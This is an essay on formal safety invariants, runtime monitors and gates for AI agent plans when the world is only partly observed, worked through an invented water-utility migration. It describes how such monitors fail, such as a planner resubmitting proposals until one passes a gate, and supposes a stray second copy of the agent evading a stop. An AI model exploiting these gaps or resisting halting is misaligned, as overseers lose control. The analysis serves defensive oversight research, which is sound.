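# Stating safety invariants for AI plans when the state of the world is only partly observed

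## Invariants, plans and hidden state

A safety invariant is a condition that holds in every state a system can reach and that rules out a specified disaster. Engineers use invariants to verify computer hardware, network protocols and control software. Invariants save work because a checker can examine single steps instead of following every possible run of the system to its end. If no permitted step leads from a state that satisfies the condition to one that violates it, no sequence of permitted steps does either.

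The same method could in principle apply to the plans of AI systems, which increasingly act on their own over many steps. If an AI system proposes a plan before acting, people or other programs can check it. Two obvious candidates for conditions that every step should keep true are "overseers can still halt the system", where overseers are the people or institutions entitled to stop it, and "no irreversible harm so far". Both are much harder to check than the conditions engineers usually prove, because they concern a world that nobody fully observes.

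### Transition systems and inductive invariants

A transition system is a mathematical description of anything that changes in steps. It consists of a set of states, a subset of initial states in which the system may start, and a relation that specifies which states may follow which. A state is everything about the system and its surroundings that affects what can happen next, whether or not anyone can observe it. A state may have several permitted successors because the environment can respond in different ways. A state is reachable if a sequence of permitted steps leads to it from an initial state.

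A state predicate is a condition that is true or false of each state, so it picks out a set: the states in which it holds. The predicate is an invariant if every reachable state belongs to that set. Testing this directly means exploring all the reachable states, and there may be infinitely many. The usual way round the difficulty is induction, which Frenkel, McMillan and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Safety Proofs with Forward-Backward Reasoning and Prophecy*, describe as a prominent approach to verifying complex systems. A predicate I proves a system safe if it meets three conditions:

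1. Every initial state satisfies I.
2. Every permitted step from a state that satisfies I ends in a state that satisfies I.
3. Every state that satisfies I is safe.

The first two conditions make I an inductive invariant, and the third makes it strong enough to guarantee safety. *Decidability and Synthesis of Abstract Inductive Invariants* (2020) states these conditions in terms of sets: the initial states lie inside I, the successors of I lie inside I, and I lies inside the safe states. A run that begins inside I therefore never leaves it.

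The second condition covers every state in I, including states the system never visits, so a property can be true of every reachable state and still fail the condition. Bradley gives an example with two whole numbers in *Understanding IC3*, a paper on a hardware-checking algorithm. Both x and y start at 1. At each step x goes up by 1, while y goes up by the old value of x, so the pair runs (1, 1), (2, 2), (3, 4), (4, 7), (5, 11) and so on. Suppose safety means that y is at least 1. This property always holds, but induction fails to prove it, because the state x = −1, y = 1 satisfies the property and one step later y is 0.

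Verification researchers call such a state a counterexample to induction. The system never reaches x = −1, but "y is at least 1" does not exclude it. Adding "x is at least 0" repairs the proof. The strengthened condition holds at the start, and each step preserves it because x only grows and y cannot fall while x is at least 0. It still allows many states that never occur, such as (7, 1), but this is harmless because they are all safe and lead only to safe states.

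Two conditions can also be inductive together when neither is inductive alone. In Bradley's second example, where each step replaces both numbers by their sum, "x is at least 0" and "y is at least 1" are inductive only together. The first now fails on its own because a negative y could make x negative, and the second because a negative x could bring y below 1.

*CIll* (2026), which uses language models to propose invariants, states the general rule that when a property is an invariant but not an inductive one, every counterexample to induction is an unreachable state. The proof then requires a fact that explains why the system cannot reach those states, and that fact may concern something the safety property never mentions. Frenkel and colleagues describe a game in which a dealer and two players pass tokens, and the second player starts without one. The dealer may hand a token to the first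 player only while the game is active, and may pick up tokens only while it is inactive. The first player may always pass a token to the second. The safety property is that the three never all hold tokens at once. It does not mention whether the game is active, but the inductive proof needs the predicate "either the game is active and the dealer has no token, or at least one player has none".

These extra facts become hard to find in large systems. According to the 2020 paper, no algorithm can decide in general whether a suitable invariant exists in most interesting settings. Frenkel and colleagues add that even confirming a proposed invariant can be difficult when its logical structure is complicated, as it is for Paxos and Raft, two protocols by which computers on a network reach agreement. These difficulties all arise with states that are written down in full.

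### A six-step plan with three hidden facts

Consider an AI agent with the job of moving a water utility's software to a new data centre. The utility migration, an invented case, has six steps:

1. Copy the database.
2. Start the new servers.
3. Replace the administrators' credentials.
4. Switch live control of the pumps to the new servers.
5. Email customers about the change.
6. Delete the old copy of the database.

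The outcome depends heavily on three facts that neither the agent nor the utility's staff can simply look up. The first is whether the backup from step 1 can be restored to a working database. A copying program can finish without an error and still leave an unusable file. The second is whether the on-call engineer's new credential, issued in step 3, works. The engineer may not try it until an emergency. The third is whether another copy of the agent is running, perhaps on an old server that nobody shut down, and perhaps still carrying out its own instructions.

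Hidden facts can interfere with induction even for a modest safety property, such as "at least one usable copy of the database exists". This property is true before step 1. If the old copy is sound and the backup is corrupt, the property is also true just before step 6, but step 6 makes it false. That state is therefore a counterexample to induction, as x = −1 was in Bradley's example.

Bradley could show that x never becomes negative because the starting values and the rule of change were both given, but nobody at the utility can show from the plan alone that the backup is not corrupt. The counterexample may be an unreachable state that a better invariant would exclude, or it may be the state the utility is actually in. Forbidding step 6 unless the backup can be restored would make the property inductive over the permitted steps. But an agent cannot make its behaviour depend on a fact it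 has no access to, so it can only make step 6 depend on something it observes, such as the result of a trial restoration.

### Observation, history and belief

An observation is what sensors, logs, tests and reports show about the state. In the migration, the copying program's log is an observation and the condition of the backup is part of the state. A history is the sequence of all actions taken and observations received so far. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a partly observed setting as acting from its history rather than from the true state.

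Bradley's numbers show how much a history can add to the latest observation. Suppose a gauge displays y but not x, and the starting values are unknown. A reading of 3 looks safe on its own, but if the previous reading was 6, the drop of 3 means that x was −3 and is now −2. The next reading will be 1, and the one after that will be 0, which is the failure. Someone with the record who knew the rule could predict this two steps ahead, even though the three readings before the failure are all acceptable. The prediction depends entirely on the rule being correct.

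Real observations are noisier, and a history then leaves several states possible with different degrees of likelihood. A belief is a probability distribution over the states compatible with the observations so far. The classic treatment comes from Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, who work with a model called a partially observable Markov decision process. It contains a set of states, a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and the probability O(s′, a, o) of then receiving observation o. (It also contains rewards, which play no part here.) After each action the agent revises its belief b by Bayes' rule:

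b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) ÷ Pr(o | a, b)

The sum gives the probability that the action led to each state. The factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the new observation, and the divisor makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises when it gets there, and the other three look identical. A command to go east succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves the robot west. If the end of the row blocks a move, the robot stays where it is. The robot is equally likely to start in any of the three ordinary squares. It goes east and does not see the goal, so its belief now assigns a probability of 0.10 to the first square and 0.45 each to the second and fourth. It goes east again and still does not see the goal, and the probability for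 the fourth square rises to 0.736. The probabilities for the first and second squares never drop to zero, because every command has some chance of failing.

When the model is correct, this distribution captures everything that past actions and observations reveal about the current state, as Kaelbling and colleagues note. Practical systems keep much less information. Wang and colleagues point out that two histories may be equivalent for predicting reward yet differ in a variable that affects which action is safe. For example, an agent judged on whether customers lose service during the migration has little reason to track whether the on-call engineer can log in.

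Safety conditions can accordingly be about three different kinds of thing, and everyday language slides between them.

| Predicate on | The backup | The engineer's access |
|---|---|---|
| States | The backup restores | The new credential opens the control system |
| Observations | The copying log ends without an error | The login service reports that it issued the credential |
| Beliefs | The probability that the backup restores is at least 0.99 | The probability that the credential works is at least 0.99 |

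Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Technical Report*, build a logic with separate predicates for states and beliefs. A state predicate is a set of hidden states, while a belief predicate is a condition on the probability distribution over those states, for example that its entropy (a measure of how spread out it is) lies below some threshold. They note that with partial knowledge, one can verify formulas about hidden states only up to a probability.

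A program can evaluate an observation predicate directly from the record, and it can calculate a belief predicate if it has a model. It cannot evaluate a state predicate in either way, yet whether the utility loses its data depends on the state. The backup can be unusable even when the log ends without an error and the calculated probability that the backup works is 0.99.

### Open and closed worlds

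A world model describes how actions change the state, and is used to check plans. Kaelbling and colleagues assume that the agent starts with a complete and correct model. That assumption describes a closed world, in which the model includes every relevant object, actor and effect, and the agent can be uncertain only about their present condition. In an open world, the model may omit some relevant objects, actors or effects.

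A careful modeller would include some of the migration's hidden facts, such as whether the backup and the engineer's credential work, and would assign a probability to each. But if the model describes a single agent, none of its states includes the second copy of the agent. Bayes' rule only moves probability among the listed states, so no observation can raise the probability of a state that is not on the list. Odd commands arriving at the pumps would shift the belief towards whichever listed explanation fitted least badly, such as a faulty valve or a network error.

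In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a framework for AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) require the world model to cover all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification, the written statement of what must stay true. Where feasible, the model should include too many possible effects rather than too few. For the migration, this might mean a model in which any number of copies of the agent may be running, so that a plan passes only if it is safe for every number. Such a model deals with the danger of extra copies only if somebody thought of that danger beforehand, and it also rejects many harmless plans.

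Dalrymple and colleagues also show how to adjust a safety proof when the model may be wrong. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan that is provably safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one per cent chance of error per step, a proof that the six-step migration is safe in the model would mean it is safe in reality with probability at least about 94 per cent. This calculation requires an estimate of ε, and in an open world nobody has a basis for estimating the rate of the errors that matter most.

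### Designs that separate planning from acting

Invariants matter most to designs in which one component proposes a plan, another checks it and a third carries it out. An influential example is *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which David Dalrymple posted as davidad on 20 December 2022. He proposed separating three kinds of work: learning a world model and drawing out what people want, planning against that model, and acting in real time. A formally verified checker would establish bounds on how the planner's policies perform. Powerful AI could speed up the checker but could not affect whether its answers were correct.

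The proposal depends on a formal property to check, which davidad called Q. He wanted the truth of Q to conservatively imply limits on some of the most important bad outcomes, but the draft did not specify what Q was. His deontic sufficiency hypothesis is the conjecture that a suitable set of safety features exists. These are features of finite trajectories, meaning whole runs of the world model and not single states.

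Drexler's *The Open Agency Model* describes a looser arrangement with a similar division of labour. Generative models propose many plans, independent critics help people choose among them, and task-oriented agents carry out the chosen plan in increments. Drexler stresses that these are roles, any of which a large and capable model could fill. Acting in increments shows why an inductive condition is needed. An overseer who approves the migration one step at a time may find each of the six steps reasonable, but this doesn't show that the whole plan is safe unless the reason for approval carries over from one step to the next.

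Dalrymple later marked his 2022 draft as largely outdated and pointed readers to its successor. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) set out a research programme for ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. It centred on a "gatekeeper" that lets an AI system operate only after checking a proof that the system meets its specification, relative to a model that human teams have audited. The specification could refer to events in the world as well as the AI's outputs. Dalrymple's example is a bound of one in ten thousand on the probability that the AI's control harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The formula for this bound contains a state predicate, "Harmed", which the thesis leaves to be defined in the modelling language.

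The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) attributes this to the pace of frontier AI, which made it more useful to build general tools than specialised AI systems to use them. In the second version of the thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann judges timely international agreement on a gatekeeper workflow less likely than before. The need for good specifications has grown, however. Ammann expects AI agents to do much of the proof work, so trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people must still understand and audit. The thesis lists water and wastewater operations as a possible application. It also proposes run-time checks on whether incoming observations still fit the model, which would give some protection if the world is more open than the modeller assumed.

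### The two sentences against the three conditions

Suppose a checker receives the migration plan and an instruction that every step must preserve "overseers can still halt the system" and "no irreversible harm so far".

The first condition is that the initial state lies inside I, and checking it requires a state predicate that is true or false of each state. The sentence "overseers can still halt the system" does not meet this requirement. Suppose the on-call engineer can stop the agent remotely, and the only other way to stop it is to drive forty minutes to the data centre and cut the power. If the engineer's new credential fails at step 3, two people with a complete description of the state, hidden facts included, could still disagree about whether the sentence is true. It does not specify which overseers count, how quickly they must succeed, or whether stopping one copy of the agent is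 enough if a second is running.

"No irreversible harm so far" is also difficult to state as an invariant because it is about the past. Two runs can reach the same servers, data and credentials even though one of them flooded a street on the way. No set of states separates these runs unless the state includes a record of what has happened. The phrase also does not define what counts as irreversible harm. Nobody can unsend the email from step 5, but if it gave customers a wrong emergency number, people could reasonably disagree about whether it was a harm and whether a correction the next morning reversed it.

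Even on a generous reading, the two sentences do not support each other as the two inequalities do in Bradley's second example, because the power to halt does not reliably guard against the harm. Suppose that just before step 6 the original database is sound, the backup is corrupt, and every overseer can stop the agent at once. Nothing irreversible has happened yet. Nobody stops the agent, because nobody knows the backup is corrupt, and it deletes the only good copy. Both sentences were true before the step and one is false after it, so their conjunction fails the second condition. The third condition cannot be checked yet, because that would require comparing I with the set of safe states, and the instruction so far defines neither.

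## True, known and probable: three versions of one predicate

Suppose the water utility, for now, defines "overseers can still halt the system" narrowly, to mean that a command sent by the on-call engineer through the stop channel stops the agent within a minute. This is a state predicate, true or false in every state of the migration. But a checker cannot evaluate it, because it receives only logs and test results, and a broken channel can produce the same logs as a working one.

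### Two states, one body of evidence

The limit on any such checker has a short proof. Let s and s′ be two states that produce the same evidence e, and let the predicate be true in s and false in s′. A check is a rule that takes the evidence and returns pass or fail, so it returns the same answer in both states. It is wrong in s′ if it passes e and wrong in s if it fails e. Randomising does not help, because a check that passes e with probability p is wrong with probability p in s′ and 1 − p in s, so the two error rates always add up to 1.

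The proof assumes nothing about the rule except its input, so a more intelligent checker faces the same limit. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, also proves the converse for monitors that watch AI agents as they run. An exact monitor exists if and only if histories the monitor can't distinguish always require the same answer. Routine engineering choices can break this condition. If the monitor's feed omits which task an approval belongs to, permission to delete a test database could pass as permission for step 6 of the migration. If a rule requires approval within the last six events, filtering out diagnostic messages to reduce the load makes an old approval look recent.

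Most evidence separates two states partly. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, extend the argument to that case, for a gate that admits or refuses the actions an AI system proposes. Take an action that is safe in s and unsafe in s′. Let α be the probability that the gate admits something unsafe in s′, and β the probability that it refuses the action in s. Let δ be the total variation distance between the evidence from the two states, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. Then

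α + β + δ ≥ 1

The gate admits the action in s with probability at least 1 − β. Moving to s′ changes that probability by at most δ, so the gate admits the action in s′ with probability at least 1 − β − δ, and α must be at least that large. For example, suppose a quick scan passes every sound backup and 70 per cent of corrupt ones, so δ is 0.3. If a gate relies on this scan and admits step 6 for 95 per cent of sound backups, it must also admit the step for at least 65 per cent of corrupt ones.

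The utility can require the predicate to hold in every state compatible with the evidence, which amounts to requiring that the predicate be known to be true. It can instead require the predicate's probability to be above some threshold, or it can gather more observations until it can tell the two states apart.

### Known: true in every compatible state

Bollig's lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) use a definition of knowledge from epistemic logic. An observer knows a property if it holds in every run of the system that is compatible with the observations so far. A monitor built on this definition has three verdicts: "true" if the observer knows that the property holds, "false" if the observer knows that it does not, and "?" otherwise. A checker that treats "?" as a refusal is sound if the model includes the run that is actually happening, but it refuses some safe cases along with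 the unsafe ones.

An agent can often act without settling what is true. Wan and colleagues let the gate admit any action that is safe in every state the evidence leaves open. If nobody knows whether the backup is sound, the agent may still email the customers, which is safe either way, but it may not delete the old database. If no proposed action is safe in every open state, control passes to a fallback that engineers certified in advance. Designers can also reduce the number of open states before the system runs. For example, a storage service that reports success only after reading the copy back and comparing it with the original rules out most states in which the log is clean but the file is damaged.

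Bollig shows that knowledge about the past persists, so an observer who knows that a fault has occurred goes on knowing it. Knowledge about the present, however, can lapse. An engineer who logged in at nine o'clock will always know that the credential worked at nine, but by noon may not know whether it still works, because a colleague could have revoked it. The invariant "the overseers know that they can halt the agent" can therefore fail even on a run where they could have halted it at every moment.

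### Whether a hidden fault will ever show

A utility that cannot always know that the stop channel works might settle for learning of a failure soon after it happens. Engineers call a system diagnosable for a fault if, whenever the fault occurs, the observer knows within some fixed number of steps D that it has occurred. Bollig credits the notion to work by Sampath and colleagues in 1995 and illustrates it with four small systems, which are easy to adapt to the stop channel. Suppose the channel sends a status message every minute and the fault itself is invisible.

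- If an alarm always starts two minutes after the fault, the system is diagnosable with a delay of two.
- If the normal messages simply continue after the fault, it is not diagnosable.
- If the message is missing in the minute of the fault and normal afterwards, an observer who counts the minutes notices at once.
- If an alarm always comes in the end but may take any length of time, the observer will eventually know, but no fixed D exists.

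A system fails to be diagnosable with delay D exactly when two of its runs look the same until D steps after a fault that occurs in only one of them. This extends the two-state argument from single states to runs. In a finite model, a program can search for such a pair in polynomial time, before the system runs. A checker could therefore reject a migration plan under which the stop channel can fail undetected, even though it cannot predict whether the channel will fail.

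Bollig also proves that an observer can detect every fault within D steps if and only if, on a run without faults, the observer can always tell that none had occurred up to D steps ago. If faults in the stop channel can take ten minutes to show, the overseers of a working channel can count on knowing only that it worked ten minutes ago. If the channel fails, an agent that needs less than a minute to delete a database could do so before the overseers find out.

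The equivalence fails when several people watch separately. In one of Bollig's examples, each fault sends a signal to only one of two observers. One of them always learns of a fault, but neither can conclude from silence that there was no fault, because the signal may have gone to the other. If the utility's engineer and the data centre's operator each receive half the alarms, they have to pool them before either can know the channel was working.

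### Probable: the stop channel from one day to the next

Few tests rule out every fault, so a strict knowledge requirement may block almost everything. Research on monitoring has long used probabilities instead. *A New Syntax and Semantics for Probabilistic Trace Expressions* (2026) traces the approach to Stoller and colleagues, who estimated the probability that a program satisfied a property when the monitor recorded only a sample of the program's events.

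Suppose the utility believes that the stop channel works with probability 0.98. A test always passes if the channel works, and passes 10 per cent of the time if it is broken. The test passes. By Bayes' rule,

Pr(works | pass) = 0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.02 × 0.10) ≈ 0.998

If the utility requires a probability of at least 0.99, the channel now qualifies, though it did not before the test. It still fails the knowledge requirement, because a broken channel sometimes passes the test. About two of every thousand channels in this position are broken.

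Suppose that the channel has a 1 per cent chance each day of failing silently, and that nobody repairs it unless they notice the failure. The probability falls below the 0.99 threshold about nineteen hours after the test, though nothing visible has happened. It is 0.998 × 0.99, or about 0.988, after one day and 0.93 after a week. Even after a perfect test, it would fall to exactly 0.99 in a day. The belief predicate is therefore not inductive, because it can become false during a step in which everybody waits. Only fresh evidence restores it, which is one reason engineers repeat stop tests.

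The result also depends on numbers that do not come from the test. If the utility had started from 0.90 instead of 0.98, the same pass would have raised the probability to only 0.989. Two overseers with identical evidence can therefore disagree about whether the condition holds. The 10 per cent is also ambiguous. If a broken channel has an independent one-in-ten chance of passing each test, a second pass on the same day raises the probability to 0.9998. If instead one broken channel in ten has a fault that the test never detects, for instance because the test command goes to the old servers, further passes add nothing. A channel with that fault passes every time, just as a working channel does.

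These probabilities are harder to calculate for real systems. *Runtime Safety and Reach-avoid Prediction of Stochastic Systems via Observation-aware Barrier Functions* (2025) applies the same rule to systems that evolve continuously. It divides the joint probability of a violation and the observed readings by the probability of the readings, and puts bounds on both probabilities. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) also deals with uncertainty about the dynamics, which for the stop channel would mean uncertainty about the 1 per cent.

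### From single steps to the whole run

An inductive invariant turns a check on single steps into a guarantee about the whole run, but a probability threshold does not. A plan with 100 steps might be run a thousand times, with runs 1 to 10 violating the safety condition at step 1, runs 11 to 20 at step 2, and so on. At each step 99 per cent of the runs are safe, but by step 100 every run has violated the condition once. If the same ten runs had failed each time, the risk over the whole plan would have been 1 per cent. With independent failures it would be 63 per cent. All three cases meet a threshold of 99 per cent at each step.

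Control engineers have names for the two requirements. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) calls a limit on the risk at each time step "stage-wise" and a limit on the risk over the whole trajectory "mission-wide". Their wording differs only in order: "at every step, the probability of safety is at least 0.99" is stage-wise, and "the probability of safety at every step is at least 0.99" is mission-wide. The stage-wise form is easier to compute and remains common. Nuchkrua and Boonto (2026) use it in *Cognitive-Flexible Control via Latent Model Reorganization with Predictive Safety Guarantees* for a controller whose physical state is hidden. It is also more practical for tasks with no end date. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) point out in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* that the probability of staying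 safe for ever is zero under mild assumptions, so a mission-wide limit would rule out every policy.

A designer can turn risk limits for each step into a limit for the whole run by adding them up. If the risk is at most 0.01 per cent at each of 100 steps, the run is safe with a probability of at least 99 per cent, however the failures are spread among runs. *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints* (2021) notes that as the run gets longer, the safety level required at each step quickly approaches certainty, which makes the controller very conservative.

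When nobody can undo a violation, the risk at the final step equals the risk over the whole run. For example, if the utility loses its last copy of the database at step 40, the copy is still missing at step 100. But the stop channel can fail at step 4 and work again at step 5, so a check at the final step would miss the interval in which nobody could have stopped the agent.

Wan and colleagues describe a less wasteful way to account for risk. The gate maintains a set of possible states that contains the true state throughout the run with probability at least 1 − Γ. If a fixed computation admits only actions that are safe for every state in the set, the risk over the whole run is at most Γ + η, where η is the risk that the safety argument prepared at design time fails. The number of steps does not appear in this sum, but someone has to establish Γ for the whole run.

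They also show that risk builds up within a single step if the AI system may try again after a refusal. Suppose a statistical test wrongly admits an unsafe action 5 per cent of the time. If the system submits ten unsafe proposals and the errors are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 40 per cent. With fifty proposals it is 92 per cent. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because planners routinely generate many candidates and keep one that passes. The remedy is to work out the whole set of admissible actions without relying on what the system proposes, and to control the probability that this set contains anything unsafe.

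Dalrymple and colleagues give the adjustment for model error over n steps as (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε is the chance of a model error at each step. This adjustment also concerns the whole run, and it needs an assumption that covers the whole run too. With ε at 1 per cent, it came to about 94 per cent for the migration, but for 100 steps it is 37 per cent. A guarantee of 99 per cent over 100 steps requires an ε of about 0.01 per cent.

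The multiplication is valid if the chance of an error at each step is at most ε, given that the model has been right at every earlier step. If we know only that the model errs in 1 per cent of all runs at each step, the errors may occur in different runs each time, and the guarantee falls to 1 − nε. That is still 94 per cent for the migration, but zero for 100 steps.

### Buying more observation

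The remaining response is to gather better evidence. A trial restoration separates a sound backup from a damaged one far better than the copying log does. Time and resources limit how many such checks anyone can run, so the choice of observations matters. *Information-Driven Active Perception for k-step Predictive Safety Monitoring* (2026) points out that when a monitor passively receives intermittent data, its estimates soon become very uncertain and its forecasts too cautious. Its method chooses the observations that most reduce uncertainty about whether the system will meet its safety specification over the next k steps.

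More observation helps only if it bears on the difference between the states. Wan and colleagues work this out for linear measurements with Gaussian noise. Their upper limit on how well the best choice of tests can separate two states grows with the square root of the number of measurements. It stays at zero if the states differ only in a respect that no available test measures. A thousand more lines of the copying log will not reveal whether the engineer's credential works. (A plan may also alter the evidence about itself, which is a separate difficulty.)

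### Variables that the model lacks

All three responses assume a closed world, with a complete list of possible states. In classical control, an engineer writes the list, and the controller keeps an estimate of any hidden quantity on it, such as a temperature it cannot read. Many robots now learn their own description of the world from camera images. If the images never reveal the temperature, the learned description may not include it, and the controller then has no estimate of the temperature and no way to represent its uncertainty about it.

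Such a robot uses a latent world model. An encoder compresses each observation into a list of numbers, the latent state, and a second component predicts how these numbers change with the robot's actions. A safety filter uses the latent state to predict which actions will end in failure and overrides them. Work on these filters usually assumes that failures are visible. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) explicitly assume that the observation alone is enough to tell whether the system has failed. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested what happens when this assumption does not hold.

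They distinguish two ways a model can fall short. In an estimation gap, the observations do not show whether the system is violating the constraint now. In a prediction gap, the observations show a violation once it happens, but do not show beforehand that it is coming.

In an experiment designed to produce an estimation gap, a robot arm held a pan of wax on a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. One filter used an ordinary colour camera, and the other used the same camera plus an infrared one. In 20 trials, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan in time, while the colour-only filter failed to do so 85 per cent of the time. The colour-only filter often intervened well before the limit, so missing the danger does not fully explain its failures. Its learned response was to leave the pan where it was. In one recorded sequence where the arm lifted the pan, the colour-only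 model wrongly predicted that lifting would lead to overheating.

A simulation in the same paper isolates the cause. A vehicle can cross a hot area, but if it overheats there, the ordinary image doesn't show this until the vehicle leaves. The filter trained with infrared drives the vehicle out before it overheats. The camera-only filter stops it inside the hot area, where it overheats without the image ever showing damage. The camera-only filter therefore kept an observation predicate true while the state predicate that mattered became false.

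The prediction gap appeared in a task where a robot poured from an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. The camera could show a spill but not the contents of the bottle. Kim and colleagues ran 50 trials with a full bottle. The camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 0.2 for more than half of the movements that caused one. A model that also used a touch sensor on the robot's finger made this mistake only once.

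#### Measuring what the observations reveal

Kim and colleagues propose a measure that can expose an estimation gap before anyone deploys the robot. Let Y be the label "safe" or "unsafe" and X the observation. The mutual information between them is

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Dividing by H(Y) gives the fraction of the uncertainty that the observation removes. The researchers estimate a lower bound on it by training a simple classifier on the encoder's output.

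For the wax, the colour camera removed about 22 per cent of the uncertainty and the infrared camera 80 per cent. Their classification accuracy was much closer, at 87 and 97 per cent, because most moments in the data are safe and a classifier scores well by usually answering "safe". A utility that reports how often its monitor is right has the same problem if its stop channel works on most days.

The measure does not detect prediction gaps. For the rice, the colour camera removed 96 per cent of the uncertainty, because a spill is obvious once it has happened. Kim and colleagues therefore added a second test, in which each model receives observations for three time steps and then predicts the next sixteen without any more. Every model had high overall accuracy. But when the two rice models disagreed, the one with touch was right about three times in four. When the two wax models disagreed,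 the one with infrared was right about 94 per cent of the time.

#### Two remedies and their cost in caution

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a third model to reconstruct both colour and infrared images from colour images alone. With this model, the filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials without an infrared camera on the robot. The extra training gave the model a representation of heat and of how lifting the pan affects it, but added no information to the colour image, which by their estimate still removed only about 15 per cent of the uncertainty. Because the wax's temperature remained uncertain, the filter lifted the pan earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared did.

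This remedy turns a missing variable into a known unknown only if somebody has already thought of that variable, and the same limit applies to extra copies of the agent. The researchers knew that temperature mattered and had an instrument to measure it.

For the rice, they kept the same models and changed only the threshold at which the filter intervenes. Conformal calibration uses recorded failures to set this threshold so that the filter allows no more than a chosen share of new failures, here 12 per cent. The filter with touch could allow any movement with a predicted spill probability below 0.24. The camera-only model underestimated the danger so often that its threshold had to be 0.02. Each filter then let the robot pour from a full bottle in 14 per cent of trials. With an empty bottle, where pouring is harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60 per cent of trials and the camera-only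 filter in 18 per cent.

The guarantee assumes that new cases resemble the recorded ones in a precise statistical sense called exchangeability. An AI planner can undermine this assumption by proposing actions that differ from those in the calibration data. Wan and colleagues note that a calibration done with one planner does not automatically carry over to another.

### How much caution merged states force

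When an encoder gives two states the same latent state, a filter cannot tell them apart, even if the original observations differed. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) measures the possible damage by how far true safety can fall among states that share a latent state. Suppose a dashboard shows the same green light whether the utility has thirty minutes of spare water pressure or two. A guarantee that starts from the thirty-minute state needs a margin of 28 minutes to hold for the true state, which could be the two-minute one.

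Calculating this margin requires access to the true state. In November 2026, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian introduced a measure that needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe (*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*). They sort the records into cells of similar latent states and similar actions. The overlap is the share of safe records whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If a filter makes one decision per cell and refuses every unsafe record, it must also refuse every safe record in the same cells, so the overlap is the smallest share of safe records it can refuse.

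The researchers compared three designs for a safety filter in a simulated maze, where a planner steers a ball to a goal and a block stands in a random place. The block appears in the camera images but not in the readings of the ball's position and speed. In the first design, a classifier takes the planner's latent state as input and learns from the safety labels. In the second, the labels also help to train the world model. In the third, a separate encoder learns from the labels alone. The researchers calibrated all three filters to accept about 2 per cent of unsafe actions.

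| Design | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted when the block is the cause | Reachable goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on the planner's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Labels added to the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The trained filters refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests because they can distinguish cases within a cell. The overlap also depends on how finely the researchers divide the records, and the results come from one maze and one world model. Still, the design that merged the fewest safe and unsafe cases also obstructed the planner least. With that filter, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, and far fewer runs ended in a collision.

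The column on the block shows a weakness of average guarantees. All three filters accepted roughly 2 per cent of all unsafe actions, but the filter on the planner's latent state accepted 15 per cent of those made unsafe by the block. To test this directly, Mootz and colleagues built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, with the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The latent-state filter gave the same answer for both scenes in every pair. The separate encoder's filter was correct on both scenes in 86 per cent of the pairs.

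The images contained the block, but the planner's encoder had discarded it. A second encoder can recover information that the first one drops, but it cannot supply what the observations never contained. The migration may involve both problems. A summary of the logs might leave out two simultaneous sessions under the agent's account, which could reveal the second copy. No log will show whether the on-call engineer's new credential opens the control system until somebody tries it.

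## The ability to halt

So far, "overseers can still halt the system" has meant that a command from the on-call engineer stops the agent within a minute. That definition assumes answers to several questions on which the utility's staff might disagree. The quoted sentence has at least six parameters, and in many states it is neither true nor false until somebody sets them all.

| Parameter | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
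|---|---|---|
| Which overseers | Anyone at the utility or the data centre | The on-call engineer alone |
| Which system | The copy of the agent that runs the migration | Every copy, and every program that any copy has started |
| What act | Anything physically possible, such as cutting the power | One command through the stop channel |
| Within what time | Before the migration ends | One minute |
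| Against what resistance | The agent carries on with its plan | The agent does anything its permissions allow |
| Ending in what condition | The agent issues no more commands | The agent issues no more commands and somebody controls the pumps |

Suppose the engineer's new credential does not work, a second copy of the agent runs on an old server, and the site operator can cut the power to the new data centre. The overseers can then halt the system under the lenient settings but not under the strict ones, and repairing the credential alone would not change the strict result.

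*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) also makes the requirement depend on stated circumstances, because different responses to a stop request may be desirable in different situations. An invariant would therefore exempt some states. For example, the utility might accept that nobody can stop the agent during the few seconds when a valve is moving.

The word "can" makes the sentence a claim about what the overseers could do, whether or not they ever do it. A migration in which nobody presses stop is therefore little evidence for or against it. The sentence is still a state predicate, since a state includes everything that affects what can happen next. It is true in exactly the states from which the overseers can force a halt, meaning that they have a way of acting that ends in a halt however the agent and its surroundings respond.

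### Computing the set backward

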